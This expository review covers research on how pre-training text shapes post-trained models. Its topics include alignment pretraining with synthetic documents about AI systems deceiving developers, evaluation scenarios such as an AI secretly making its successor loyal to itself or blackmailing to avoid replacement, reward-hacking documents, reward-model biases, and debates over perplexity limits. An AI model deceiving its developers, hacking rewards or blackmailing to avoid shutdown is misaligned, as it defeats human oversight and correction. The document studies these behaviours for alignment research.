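Researchers can test how pre-training text affects the finished model by changing the text, applying the same post-training to every version, and comparing the results. Finding a base model's feature in its post-trained version does not show how the model would have turned out without that feature. A difference that remains after post-training could be a concept, such as a clearer grasp of what deception is, or a tendency, such as a habit of predicting that an AI system will deceive. The two are easy to confuse because most tests measure only what a model does.

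### Four corpora and one post-training recipe

Web text includes many descriptions of AI systems, from science fiction to research on how they might mislead their developers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked in *Alignment Pretraining* whether models that learn from this text come to behave like the AI systems it describes. Under the persona selection model, they should, because the text shapes a model's expectations about AI assistants. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI.

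One model learned from ordinary, unfiltered text. For another, the researchers removed every document that matched a list of AI-related terms, about 9% of the pre-training documents, and repeated other documents to make up the difference. The remaining two models learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic news articles, research papers, stories and similar documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set of synthetic documents, AI systems facing a high-stakes decision took a misaligned action, such as deceiving their developers, while in the other they considered such an action but chose the aligned one.

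Tice and colleagues tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two options. In one, an AI designing its successor can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety. Each of these questions had thousands of synthetic documents describing similar situations. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

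Every model then went through the same post-training, with SFT on about 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 260,000 pairs. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after post-training. For the "after" figures, the models were given an instruction describing them as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Some models received the synthetic documents only in midtraining (the last 9% of base-model training) or only in a short extra stage at the end.

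| Text about AI | Before, article questions | Before, textbook questions | After, article questions | After, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Misaligned examples in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Misaligned examples in a final stage | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
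| Aligned examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Aligned examples in midtraining | 6% | 4% | 14% | 13% |
| Aligned examples in a final stage | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

Examples of well-behaved AI made the largest difference. They cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% before post-training. After post-training, the rate was still 9% with the examples, compared with 34% without them. The effect was about as large on the textbook questions, so the models had not just memorised answers. Adding half a billion synthetic tokens at the end of training worked about as well as spreading eleven times as many throughout.

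Filtering helped less, and it was crude. One document it removed was mostly a podcast host's advertisement for a networking course, followed by a remark about conflict between intelligent species. The filtered and unfiltered corpora therefore differ in more than their treatment of AI.

Before post-training, the model given documents about misaligned AI throughout its training made slightly more misaligned choices than the unfiltered model on the article questions, and no more on the textbook questions. After post-training, it made misaligned choices 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make the behaviour easier to target in post-training. However, the models given such documents only late in training ended up with higher rates than the unfiltered model, at 42% and 43%.

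These results conflict less than they seem to. Post-training lowered the rate by 30 percentage points in the model with misaligned examples throughout, by 25 and 31 points in the two that saw them late, and by only 11 points in the unfiltered model. The first three models may therefore have been easier to correct than the unfiltered one, and the two late ones may have ended higher because they started higher. This comparison is rough, because a model that starts at 74% can fall further and the prompts before and after post-training were different.

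The low figure of 21% may also be partly an accident of one training run. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for why that model's rate had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, although the proportion of misaligned documents had not changed. They trained one model per corpus, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

### How much the two-choice test can show

A model that guessed at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, and so would one that always picked the first option, because Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders. The unfiltered base model's rate was close to that, at 45%, and its answers depended on the order more than any other model's. Some of the fall from 45% to 9% may therefore come from learning to answer these questions consistently rather than from losing a tendency to misbehave.

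The unfiltered model also made misaligned choices unusually often after post-training. Tice and colleagues gave the article questions, with the same instruction, to three post-trained models of similar size from other developers, none of which had been trained on the synthetic documents. Llama 2 7B made misaligned choices 19% of the time, OLMo 3 7B 13% and OLMo 2 7B 8%. Ordinary training can therefore produce about as low a rate as adding the aligned examples did, and adding such examples to a stronger training recipe could reduce the rate by much less than 25 points.

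Post-training might have closed more of the gap if its data had covered the same risks as the test. The safety examples dealt mainly with misuse and toxicity, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test measured deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour. Post-training also did not include reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that the effects of differences in the pre-training corpus can persist through substantial post-training, but it did not test post-training designed to remove them.

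Most of the benefit seems to depend on documents that closely resemble the test. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but it helped much less. Differences in traits such as narcissism mostly disappeared after post-training. When the researchers fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all of them showed emergent misalignment, and no corpus consistently protected against it. The effect on the two-choice test was more durable under harmless training, as another 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python barely changed the rates.

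OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), the closest attempt at replication so far, found the same limit more clearly. The researchers started with a pre-trained model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, another on the same number of misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

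On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order. Compared with the original study, the differences were smaller and all three copies chose the aligned option much more often. But on a range of chat tests, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly scored about the same. The aligned copy did better on a test of whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid replacement, while the misaligned copy did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well on every chat test as the copy with no added documents. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly on agentic tests, which included a programming task that a model could pass only by cheating.

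This experiment did not exactly repeat the earlier one, because the documents were added only late in training, totalled about 340 million tokens and were not mixed with other text. The model was also more capable and reasoned before answering. Even so, the result weakens the claim that models come to behave the way their training text says AI systems behave. If they did, the two sets of documents should have had opposite effects in realistic tests as well. OpenAI suggests that either set may make alignment failures more salient to a model, so that it learns good behaviour from fewer examples in reinforcement learning. If so, the documents would affect the model's concept of alignment failure rather than its tendency to behave well or badly.

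Other evidence gives more support to the idea that changing the text changes behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a response). One kind of document increased reward hacking and another reduced it, and these changes could often persist through further post-training.

The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that a model with a good understanding of its own situation might recognise that the flattering documents are meant to shape its behaviour, and come to distrust its developers. The post calls this speculative, and models of 6.9 billion parameters are probably too weak to test it on.

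### Reward models and the values of their base models

The pre-training text could also influence an assistant indirectly, through the reward model, which usually starts as a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reward model's scores reflect only the preference data.

Researchers asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared the scores for two lists of words used by psychologists, one about agency, such as "success" and "ability", and one about communion, such as "love" and "friendship". Models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed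 when the question was about the worst thing ever. The difference was one of degree, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, on average 3.7 against 2.3. The Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words.

The same split appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves gave to these words, both before and after post-training. To look beyond the two lists, Christian and colleagues used the formula for the best model under a penalty, which also shows that any two models imply a reward. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it probability q, then log q − log p is, up to scale and a constant, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Very rare tokens can have huge ratios, so the researchers weighted each token by its average probability:

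score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p).

If a meaningless token has probability 10⁻¹² in Gemma and 10⁻⁶ in Llama, the difference in logarithms is 13.8, but the score is only about 0.000007. A word that goes from 10% to 60% has a difference of only 1.8 but a score of 0.63. When the researchers compared small post-trained versions of the two models, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token, and "Love" had the lowest except for a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that they tried.

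Existing reward models might differ because their developers trained them differently, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same preference data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed, and then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, more data left a smaller gap, and roughly 100,000 comparisons were needed to mitigate it. The source of the comparisons made little difference. A third family, Qwen, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 comparisons.

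Another group's reward models still showed a marked gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. That training included a term that helps preserve the base model's ability to write text, and this term may also have preserved the base model's leanings.

The base model's ranking probably persisted partly because few of the comparisons concerned freedom or love, so the data provided little basis for changing it. A developer who collected comparisons specifically about freedom and love might need far fewer of them to change the ranking.

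The title's claim about pre-training goes somewhat further than the retraining experiment supports. Christian and colleagues started from versions of Llama and Gemma that had already been through post-training, which could have strengthened the split. The two models also differ in size, design and vocabulary, as well as in pre-training text. The experiment therefore shows that the starting model matters. Pre-training is a probable source of the split because the split also appears in the pre-trained versions, but nobody has traced it to particular documents.

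Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached a similar result for 32 cognitive biases. One was anchoring, in which a model recommends a larger budget share after someone asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B each on both models' instruction data, with three random seeds for each combination. The resulting patterns of bias grouped more closely by base model than by fine-tuning data.

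Some of these biases were barely visible before fine-tuning. One measure tested whether believing a conclusion affects judgements of the argument for it, with 0 meaning no bias. OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03 before fine-tuning, and −0.32 and 0.50 after each model's original fine-tuning. A base model can therefore influence a bias that it barely shows, and testing only the base model would miss this. But OLMo and T5 also differ in design, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between Llama and Gemma.

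### Keeping harmful text, labelling it or removing it

Experiments on toxic text, such as insults and threats, come closer to separating knowledge from behaviour. One approach is to keep the toxic text and label it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, based on a classifier's toxicity score, and gave the finished model the "good" marker when it generated text. The classifier's estimated probability that the output was toxic averaged 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pre-training.

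Korbak and colleagues also took ordinary models that had completed half or 90% of pre-training and trained them with the markers on about as much text as remained. Neither matched the model that had markers from the start. In a similar experiment on leaking personal information, the model with markers from the start took ten rounds of adversarial prompting to behave as badly as a fine-tuned model did after one. However, the models with markers from the start had seen many more of them, so these experiments did not separate the benefit of starting early from the benefit of more feedback.

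*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text from the pre-training data made a large model produce less toxic text, but also made it worse at recognising toxicity. Filtering may therefore make an assistant worse at moderating a forum or detecting insults in its own drafts.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, instead added toxic text to the pre-training data. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus posts from the anonymous forum 4chan that made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained each version twice with different seeds.

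Their reasoning was that a model has more features than dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap. They measured the overlap of feature i by its closest neighbour:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j,

where each v is a direction of length 1, so Eᵢ is the feature's largest cosine with any other, ignoring the sign. If toxicity shares a direction with something harmless, suppressing it will damage the harmless feature too. In a toy model, a rare feature overlapped less with others as examples of it became more common in the training data.

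Measurements on the larger models fit this account. Toxicity probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% forum text than in the one trained with none. Probes also reached high accuracy on more of that model's components.

The table shows how toxic the model's output was in a test with prompts about minority groups. Scores run from 0 (least toxic) to 100 (most toxic).

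| Treatment after pre-training | Clean text only | 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering away from toxicity | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering away from toxicity | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model pre-trained on forum text started out more toxic than the clean model but was less toxic after every treatment. DPO lowered its toxicity score by 22 points, compared with under 3 for the clean model. The difference between the two was much smaller with SFT, perhaps because SFT includes no examples of what to avoid. Strong steering made the forum-trained model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering had little effect on this.

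Toxicity after steering was lowest with about 10% toxic forum text and rose again beyond that. The best proportion would probably differ for larger models. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so the improvement did not come from reducing it, but the forum posts added slang and informal argument as well as toxicity. A control with harmless informal text would show whether the toxicity itself helped.

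The timing of interventions during pre-training also matters. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the data and methods fixed and started safety interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% to 60% often gave the most robust models, especially after later harmless fine-tuning. Starting at 0% made models easier to steer when the generation method favoured safe text. Earlier starts also let probes separate safe and harmful text more cleanly, though the models with the cleanest separation were not always the most robust.

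Filtering seems better suited to specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on a dangerous area of biology before training models from scratch. The models had much less knowledge of that area but did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered text. They also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing subject, whereas a few hundred steps of further training typically defeat safeguards added after pre-training. This agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning teaches new facts slowly.

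The filtered models lacked particular facts but had kept enough general understanding to use those facts when a prompt supplied them. Filtering out facts is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a corpus lacked a broad concept such as honesty, which appears in nearly every kind of text.

### Telling a concept from a tendency

Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on whether later training only inherits the base model's tendencies. Adding forum text to pre-training made the model more toxic before DPO but less toxic after it. If only the tendency had carried over, the model should have stayed more toxic. Probes for toxicity were also more accurate with the added text, which suggests that a model that represents toxicity more distinctly gives training a better target. This is good support for the selection view, but only for one concept in small models.

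A missing concept cannot explain why the Llama and Gemma reward models rank differently, because both base models have certainly learned what love and freedom are. The base models started with different tendencies, and identical preference training did not fully remove the difference. The selection view allows for this because selection begins from the base model's probabilities. The starting-point view also allows for it, since training that starts in different places can end in different places, and this explanation needs no claim about concepts.

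Tice and colleagues' results do not show whether the synthetic documents taught the models what misaligned behaviour is or made particular answers more probable. Even the aligned examples could have taught a model what misaligned behaviour is, since the AI systems in them often consider it before refusing. The drop after post-training in the models trained on documents about misaligned AI resembles Li and colleagues' result, but there are no probe measurements for it.

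Tice and colleagues have released their models, so others could train probes for deception on each base model and then count how many preference comparisons each needs to reach the same low rate of misaligned choices. If the documents about misaligned AI taught the concept, the models trained on them should have more accurate probes and improve more with each comparison, even from a worse start. If the documents changed only the tendency, those models should need more comparisons, in proportion to how far their rate of misaligned choices has to fall.

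## Why models with equal pre-training loss fine-tune differently

Llama and Gemma kept different leanings after training on the same preference data, but they had also been pre-trained on different text. Even base models pre-trained on the same text, with about equal pre-training loss (the usual measure of how well a base model predicts text), can respond very differently to identical fine-tuning.

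### A lottery among 278 models

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied this in an artificial world where they knew what a good representation would look like. The world has 5,175 cities, each with a position on a flat map. The pre-training text contains only geometric facts about the cities, which are identified by codes. For example, dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728 gives the distance between two cities. The text never gives the cities' positions, but a model that works out something like a map can use it to predict all seven kinds of statement in the text.

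Yang and Park trained 278 copies of a small six-layer transformer on this text, varying only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned every copy on a task absent from pre-training. Given four cities, the model had to state the angle between the line from the first city to the second and the line from the third to the fourth.

In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world, while the test examples mixed the two groups. A model with separate good maps of the two regions could do well on the training examples, but to do well on the test it needed a single map with both groups in the right places. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees, so random guessing would score about 20/360, or 0.06. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10.

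The final pre-training losses were all within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 0.30. Another 216 scored no higher than 0.205, which Yang and Park count as failing to generalise. Most of these models had still learned the task for cities within one group, where median accuracy across all 278 was 0.89.

Models with lower pre-training loss tended to do slightly better after fine-tuning, but differences in loss accounted for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy. The 27 models with the lowest loss included two of the best 15, while a random 27 would include one or two. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 models from the point at which each first reached the same loss. Accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, and mostly the same models did well.

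Chance during fine-tuning mattered much less than the choice of pre-trained model, which accounted for about 74% of the variation in accuracy when Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each. They also paired the initial weights of ten models with one another's data orders. A model's original score did not predict how well either its initial weights or its data order did in the new pairings, so a developer cannot simply reuse the initial weights of a model that did well.

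The random seed may also account for some of the differences between Tice and colleagues' models. Nobody knows how large its effect is on traits like honesty, which are very different from angles between cities.

### Copying a representation from one model to another

To test whether the internal map caused the difference, Yang and Park first added a signal encoding each city's true coordinates to that city's activations throughout pre-training and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed test rose from 0.17 to 0.90. It stayed at 0.17 when they shuffled the coordinates, giving each city a consistent but wrong position. The improvement therefore came from the correct geometry, not just from having a consistent signal for each city.

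This shows how much a good representation can help, but the models did not have to learn that representation. They got the coordinates from the added signal, and their accuracy fell to chance or below when Yang and Park removed the signal.

The next experiment used a representation that a model had learned by itself. Yang and Park took one of the three best models as a teacher and trained two poor models to imitate its activations at the fifth layer. For a text x, this added a penalty of

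|h(x) − h_teacher(x)|²,

where h(x) is the list of activations in the model being trained. They applied the penalty first on ordinary pre-training text and then throughout fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the same poor models to imitate the teacher's output probabilities instead.

The table gives the accuracy on the mixed test. The last column is for a model whose pre-training text never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere.

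| Training | Poor model 1 | Poor model 2 | Model with separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Copying outputs, penalty five times as large | 0.11 | 0.10 | Not tested |
| Copying the teacher's representation | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

After copying the teacher's outputs, the two poor models matched its most likely next token 83% or 84% of the time, up from 81%, but they generalised no better. Models can therefore make very similar predictions from representations that differ in how useful they are for a later task.

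The penalty was needed during fine-tuning to protect the copied representation. Without it, one poor model reached 0.20 and then fell back to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to damage a good representation even when the task doesn't require changing it. Among the original models, the weights changed least in those that generalised best.

Yang and Park then fine-tuned all the models with a penalty for changing their fifth-layer activations quickly. Accuracy on ordinary within-group questions had been high for most models, but now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. The models with poor representations could no longer learn the task well, which suggests that they had previously learned it by distorting their maps to fit the examples.

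The models with separate maps for the two groups of cities are the clearest case of later training failing to build a missing representation. Yang and Park trained such models further on all seven original kinds of statement, now relating cities across the two groups. This supplied the missing information directly, but none of 25 runs exceeded an accuracy of 0.205 afterwards. The network could hold a joint map, since copying one from a teacher raised accuracy to 0.32, but ordinary training did not produce one once the separate maps were in place.

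These experiments support the idea that fine-tuning works best when it can use an existing representation. They also show a limit of the selection view, because all 278 models were trained on the same facts and most had not organised them into a map that the new task could use. A concept's presence in the corpus therefore doesn't guarantee that a base model will represent it well. The starting-point view fits the variation between seeds, but it doesn't explain why true coordinates helped so much and shuffled ones did not.

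### The same test in language models

The Pythia family of public language models includes ten training runs at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differ only in seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned the resulting models on invented facts about 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries. The training text gave each person's city and each city's country. For 240 of the people, it also included questions about which country they lived in. Yang and Park then tested the models on the same question about the other 160 people, which required combining two facts the models had learned separately. Guessing would score 0.05.

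The weakest 160-million-parameter model scored 0.222 after ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 0.256 in a control where Yang and Park held its activations close to their original values during fine-tuning, and 0.403 with activations copied from a stronger model at the tenth of its twelve layers. Limiting how much the activations change therefore explains only a small part of the improvement. Copying activations at the second layer did no better than the control.

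At the larger size, copying deep layers raised one weak model's accuracy from 0.278 to between 0.47 and 0.56, depending on the settings. Copying outputs again left accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, even though the models' next-token predictions matched the teacher's 92% to 96% of the time. Yang and Park found the successful settings by searching, after their first attempts, with shallower layers and a stronger penalty, did no better than the control.

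For the larger models, Yang and Park chose as teachers the two that did best when fine-tuning limited changes to their activations. One of these scored only 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, about the same as the weaker of the two models it was supposed to help, yet its representation helped both. In the artificial world, too, a teacher's score after ordinary fine-tuning poorly predicted how much its representation helped other models. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, because the result of ordinary fine-tuning also depends on how much the training disturbs the representation.

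Yang and Park acknowledge that their findings come mostly from an artificial world and may not hold for much larger models. They found no reliable way to recognise a good representation before fine-tuning. Simple measures of its geometry were almost useless. The best predictor was how well a probe could read the correct angle from the base model's activations, but the 27 models with the highest probe scores included only 7 of the best 15.

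### Facts that a model can recite but not use

The way a model stores facts also affects fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models could memorise a fact in pre-training and still be unable to answer questions about it. If the pre-training text always presented the fact in the same form, accuracy could be 0% however much instruction fine-tuning followed. Models answered reliably only if the text presented the fact in varied forms, such as paraphrases, translations or reordered sentences.

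Suppose a corpus mentions an engineer only once, in the sentence "Ada Holt trained in Delft, spent thirty years building bridges and retired to Leeds." A model might learn that "Leeds" follows the preceding words without connecting it to Holt's name. It could then complete the sentence correctly but fail when asked where Holt retired, because the question contains her name but not the rest of the sentence. If the corpus contained several differently worded accounts, her name would be the most reliable predictor of "Leeds". Models trained on either corpus could have equally low loss on the original sentence.

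This matters for the selection view because later training may be unable to access information that is present in the weights. It also affects how to interpret Gekhman and colleagues' study of facts, since some facts they classed as unknown may have been in the pre-training text and even in the model's weights. If so, the slow learning of those facts would be due at least partly to poor storage rather than complete absence.

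Allen-Zhu and Li recommend using small models to rewrite pre-training text in several ways. Rewriting should help most with obscure facts, because well-known ones already appear on the web in many wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li also recommend adding instruction data before pre-training ends, as Olmo 3's developers recently did in its midtraining stage.

Yang and Park's later experiments suggest that the problem extends to relations between facts, since cross-group statements added after pre-training did not connect the separate maps. The Pythia models had a milder form of this problem. Even the best of the ten larger models correctly answered only 54% of the questions that required combining two facts, although its fine-tuning text had stated both.

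### When more pre-training makes fine-tuning worse

Longer pre-training normally lowers the loss, but it can also make a model more fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each in the same ways. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that worked best on the fine-tuning task.

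Springer and colleagues studied a base model that kept improving until its training ended at 3 trillion tokens. They compared the final checkpoint with the one from 2.3 trillion tokens after both were fine-tuned on conversations. The final checkpoint did up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions and about 2% worse on science questions. Overall, its fine-tuned performance fell to the level of a checkpoint that had seen half as much text. They call this "catastrophic overtraining", although the losses in these tests were modest.

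Public checkpoints from one training run are not ideal for this comparison. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pre-training, so the later checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. Springer and colleagues therefore trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

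They first added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. If P(T) is the base model's perplexity (its loss on a scale where lower is still better) after T tokens, and D(T) is the increase caused by the noise, the result is

perplexity after the change = P(T) + D(T).

With more training, P falls and D rises. At first P falls faster, so extra training helps, but eventually D rises faster and the total gets worse. This turning point came earlier with more noise. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern, and the turning point came earlier at higher learning rates. Smaller updates reduce the damage but limit how much the model can learn from fine-tuning.

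Here fine-tuning too easily destroys part of what the model learned in pre-training. This differs from the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues reported, in which pre-trained weights seemed less able to absorb new information. It also qualifies Aghajanyan and colleagues' finding that longer pre-training reduces a task's intrinsic dimension, because a model may need to change in fewer directions and still be damaged more by each change.

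Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B. If this ratio determines when the effect begins, larger models can train on far more text before it appears. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter, so the effect could still matter for small models trained on very large corpora. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning, which damaged other abilities much less than SFT did in Shi and colleagues' comparison.

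*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the problem instead to the falling learning rate, which leaves the weights in a "sharp" region, where small changes to them have a large effect on the model's predictions. In its tests on five language models with public checkpoints, sharpness rose during pre-training. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished with a learning rate of zero, so the final value alone cannot explain why longer training made them more fragile. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, and both explanations may be partly right.

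Developers may be able to avoid some of this fragility. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) varied weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. Stronger weight decay produced base models that gained more from fine-tuning. Some of them did worse than other models before fine-tuning and better afterwards, so a developer who chose the setting with the lowest pre-training loss could end up with a worse fine-tuned model. Stronger weight decay also made concepts easier to separate linearly in the models' activations. This might partly explain the larger gains, but stronger weight decay also reduced overfitting, which could have contributed.

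These findings support one part of the starting-point view, that ease of training is a property of the weights separate from how much knowledge they encode. They are evidence against any version of the view in which more pre-training always makes later training easier.

### The dispute over loss as a yardstick

Pre-training loss became a policy question in late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that other training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large corpus. Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure for developers, and suggested limits they would agree not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

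Pre-training loss, also called log-perplexity, is the base model's average loss per token on text it has not seen. OpenAI measured it on its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

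Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss is "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but objected to using it alone to set a limit, partly because it does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pre-training loss but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

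In the seed experiments, Yang and Park gave every model the same fine-tuning, so the differences came from the base models. GPT-4o and o3, by contrast, had very different post-training and may even share a base model, given how close their losses are. Their scores show that post-training can add a great deal to a finished model's measured capability. They don't show whether it built new abilities or made existing ones more reliable, so Pachocki's claim about harnessing could still be right.

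*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly suggests that most of OpenAI's progress in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from post-training and reasoning models, because the company's loss changed little over that longer period.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much capability changes when loss stays the same, using 19 reasoning models with public weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a linear regression that predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks, from its base model's loss and its release date. Together these explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the best open models' gain of 13.3 points a year. If the same were true of the leading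 companies' models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially if a limit pushed companies to put more effort into post-training.

Some of those 6.9 points may come from base models that respond better to post-training at the same loss, as Han and colleagues' models did, rather than from better post-training methods. The formula cannot separate the two effects because it uses the release date as a proxy for everything that improved over time.

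Ivanov's close fit is compatible with the weak relationship that Yang and Park found because Ivanov's models, which ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, differed widely in loss, while the losses of the 278 small models were nearly the same. Loss can be a good way to tell strong base models from weak ones without being much help in choosing between two with similar losses.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between laboratories because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/8, which is a loss of 3 bits. The loss is 3 bits per token if a model treats the word as one token, but 1.5 if it splits the word in two. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring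 loss per character, or correcting for the difference in some other way as Ivanov did, largely solves this problem.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Kaplan warns that companies could change their training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be extremely capable. Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Kaplan would rather track the capability of finished models alongside loss.

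A base model's coverage, the probability it already gives to good responses, may be a better predictor of how it will respond to reinforcement learning than its average loss over all text.

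## Whether reinforcement learning can reach what the base model could not produce

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model writes during training. If the model never solves a problem, a program that checks its answers has no correct answer to reward. Supporters of the selection view therefore expect reinforcement learning to make rare successes common, while supporters of the construction view expect it to find new solutions as well. Researchers have tested this mainly by giving base models hundreds of attempts at each problem to see whether they match models trained with reinforcement learning.

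### Coverage and the cost of a rare solution

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define coverage by comparing the base model π₀ with a target q, a distribution of responses that one would like the model to give. For a number N, they write

Cov_N = probability that q(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ≥ N,

where x is a random prompt and y is a random response from the target. Cov_N is thus the share of the target's responses that are at least N times likelier under the target than under the model. A lower value is better, because it means that fewer good responses are very rare in the model.

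Suppose the target always gives one particular correct solution to each of 100 problems. The base model gives that solution a probability of 0.01 on 70 of the problems and 0.00001 on the other 30, so the ratios are 100 and 100,000. Cov_N is then 30% for N = 1,000 and zero for N = 1,000,000.

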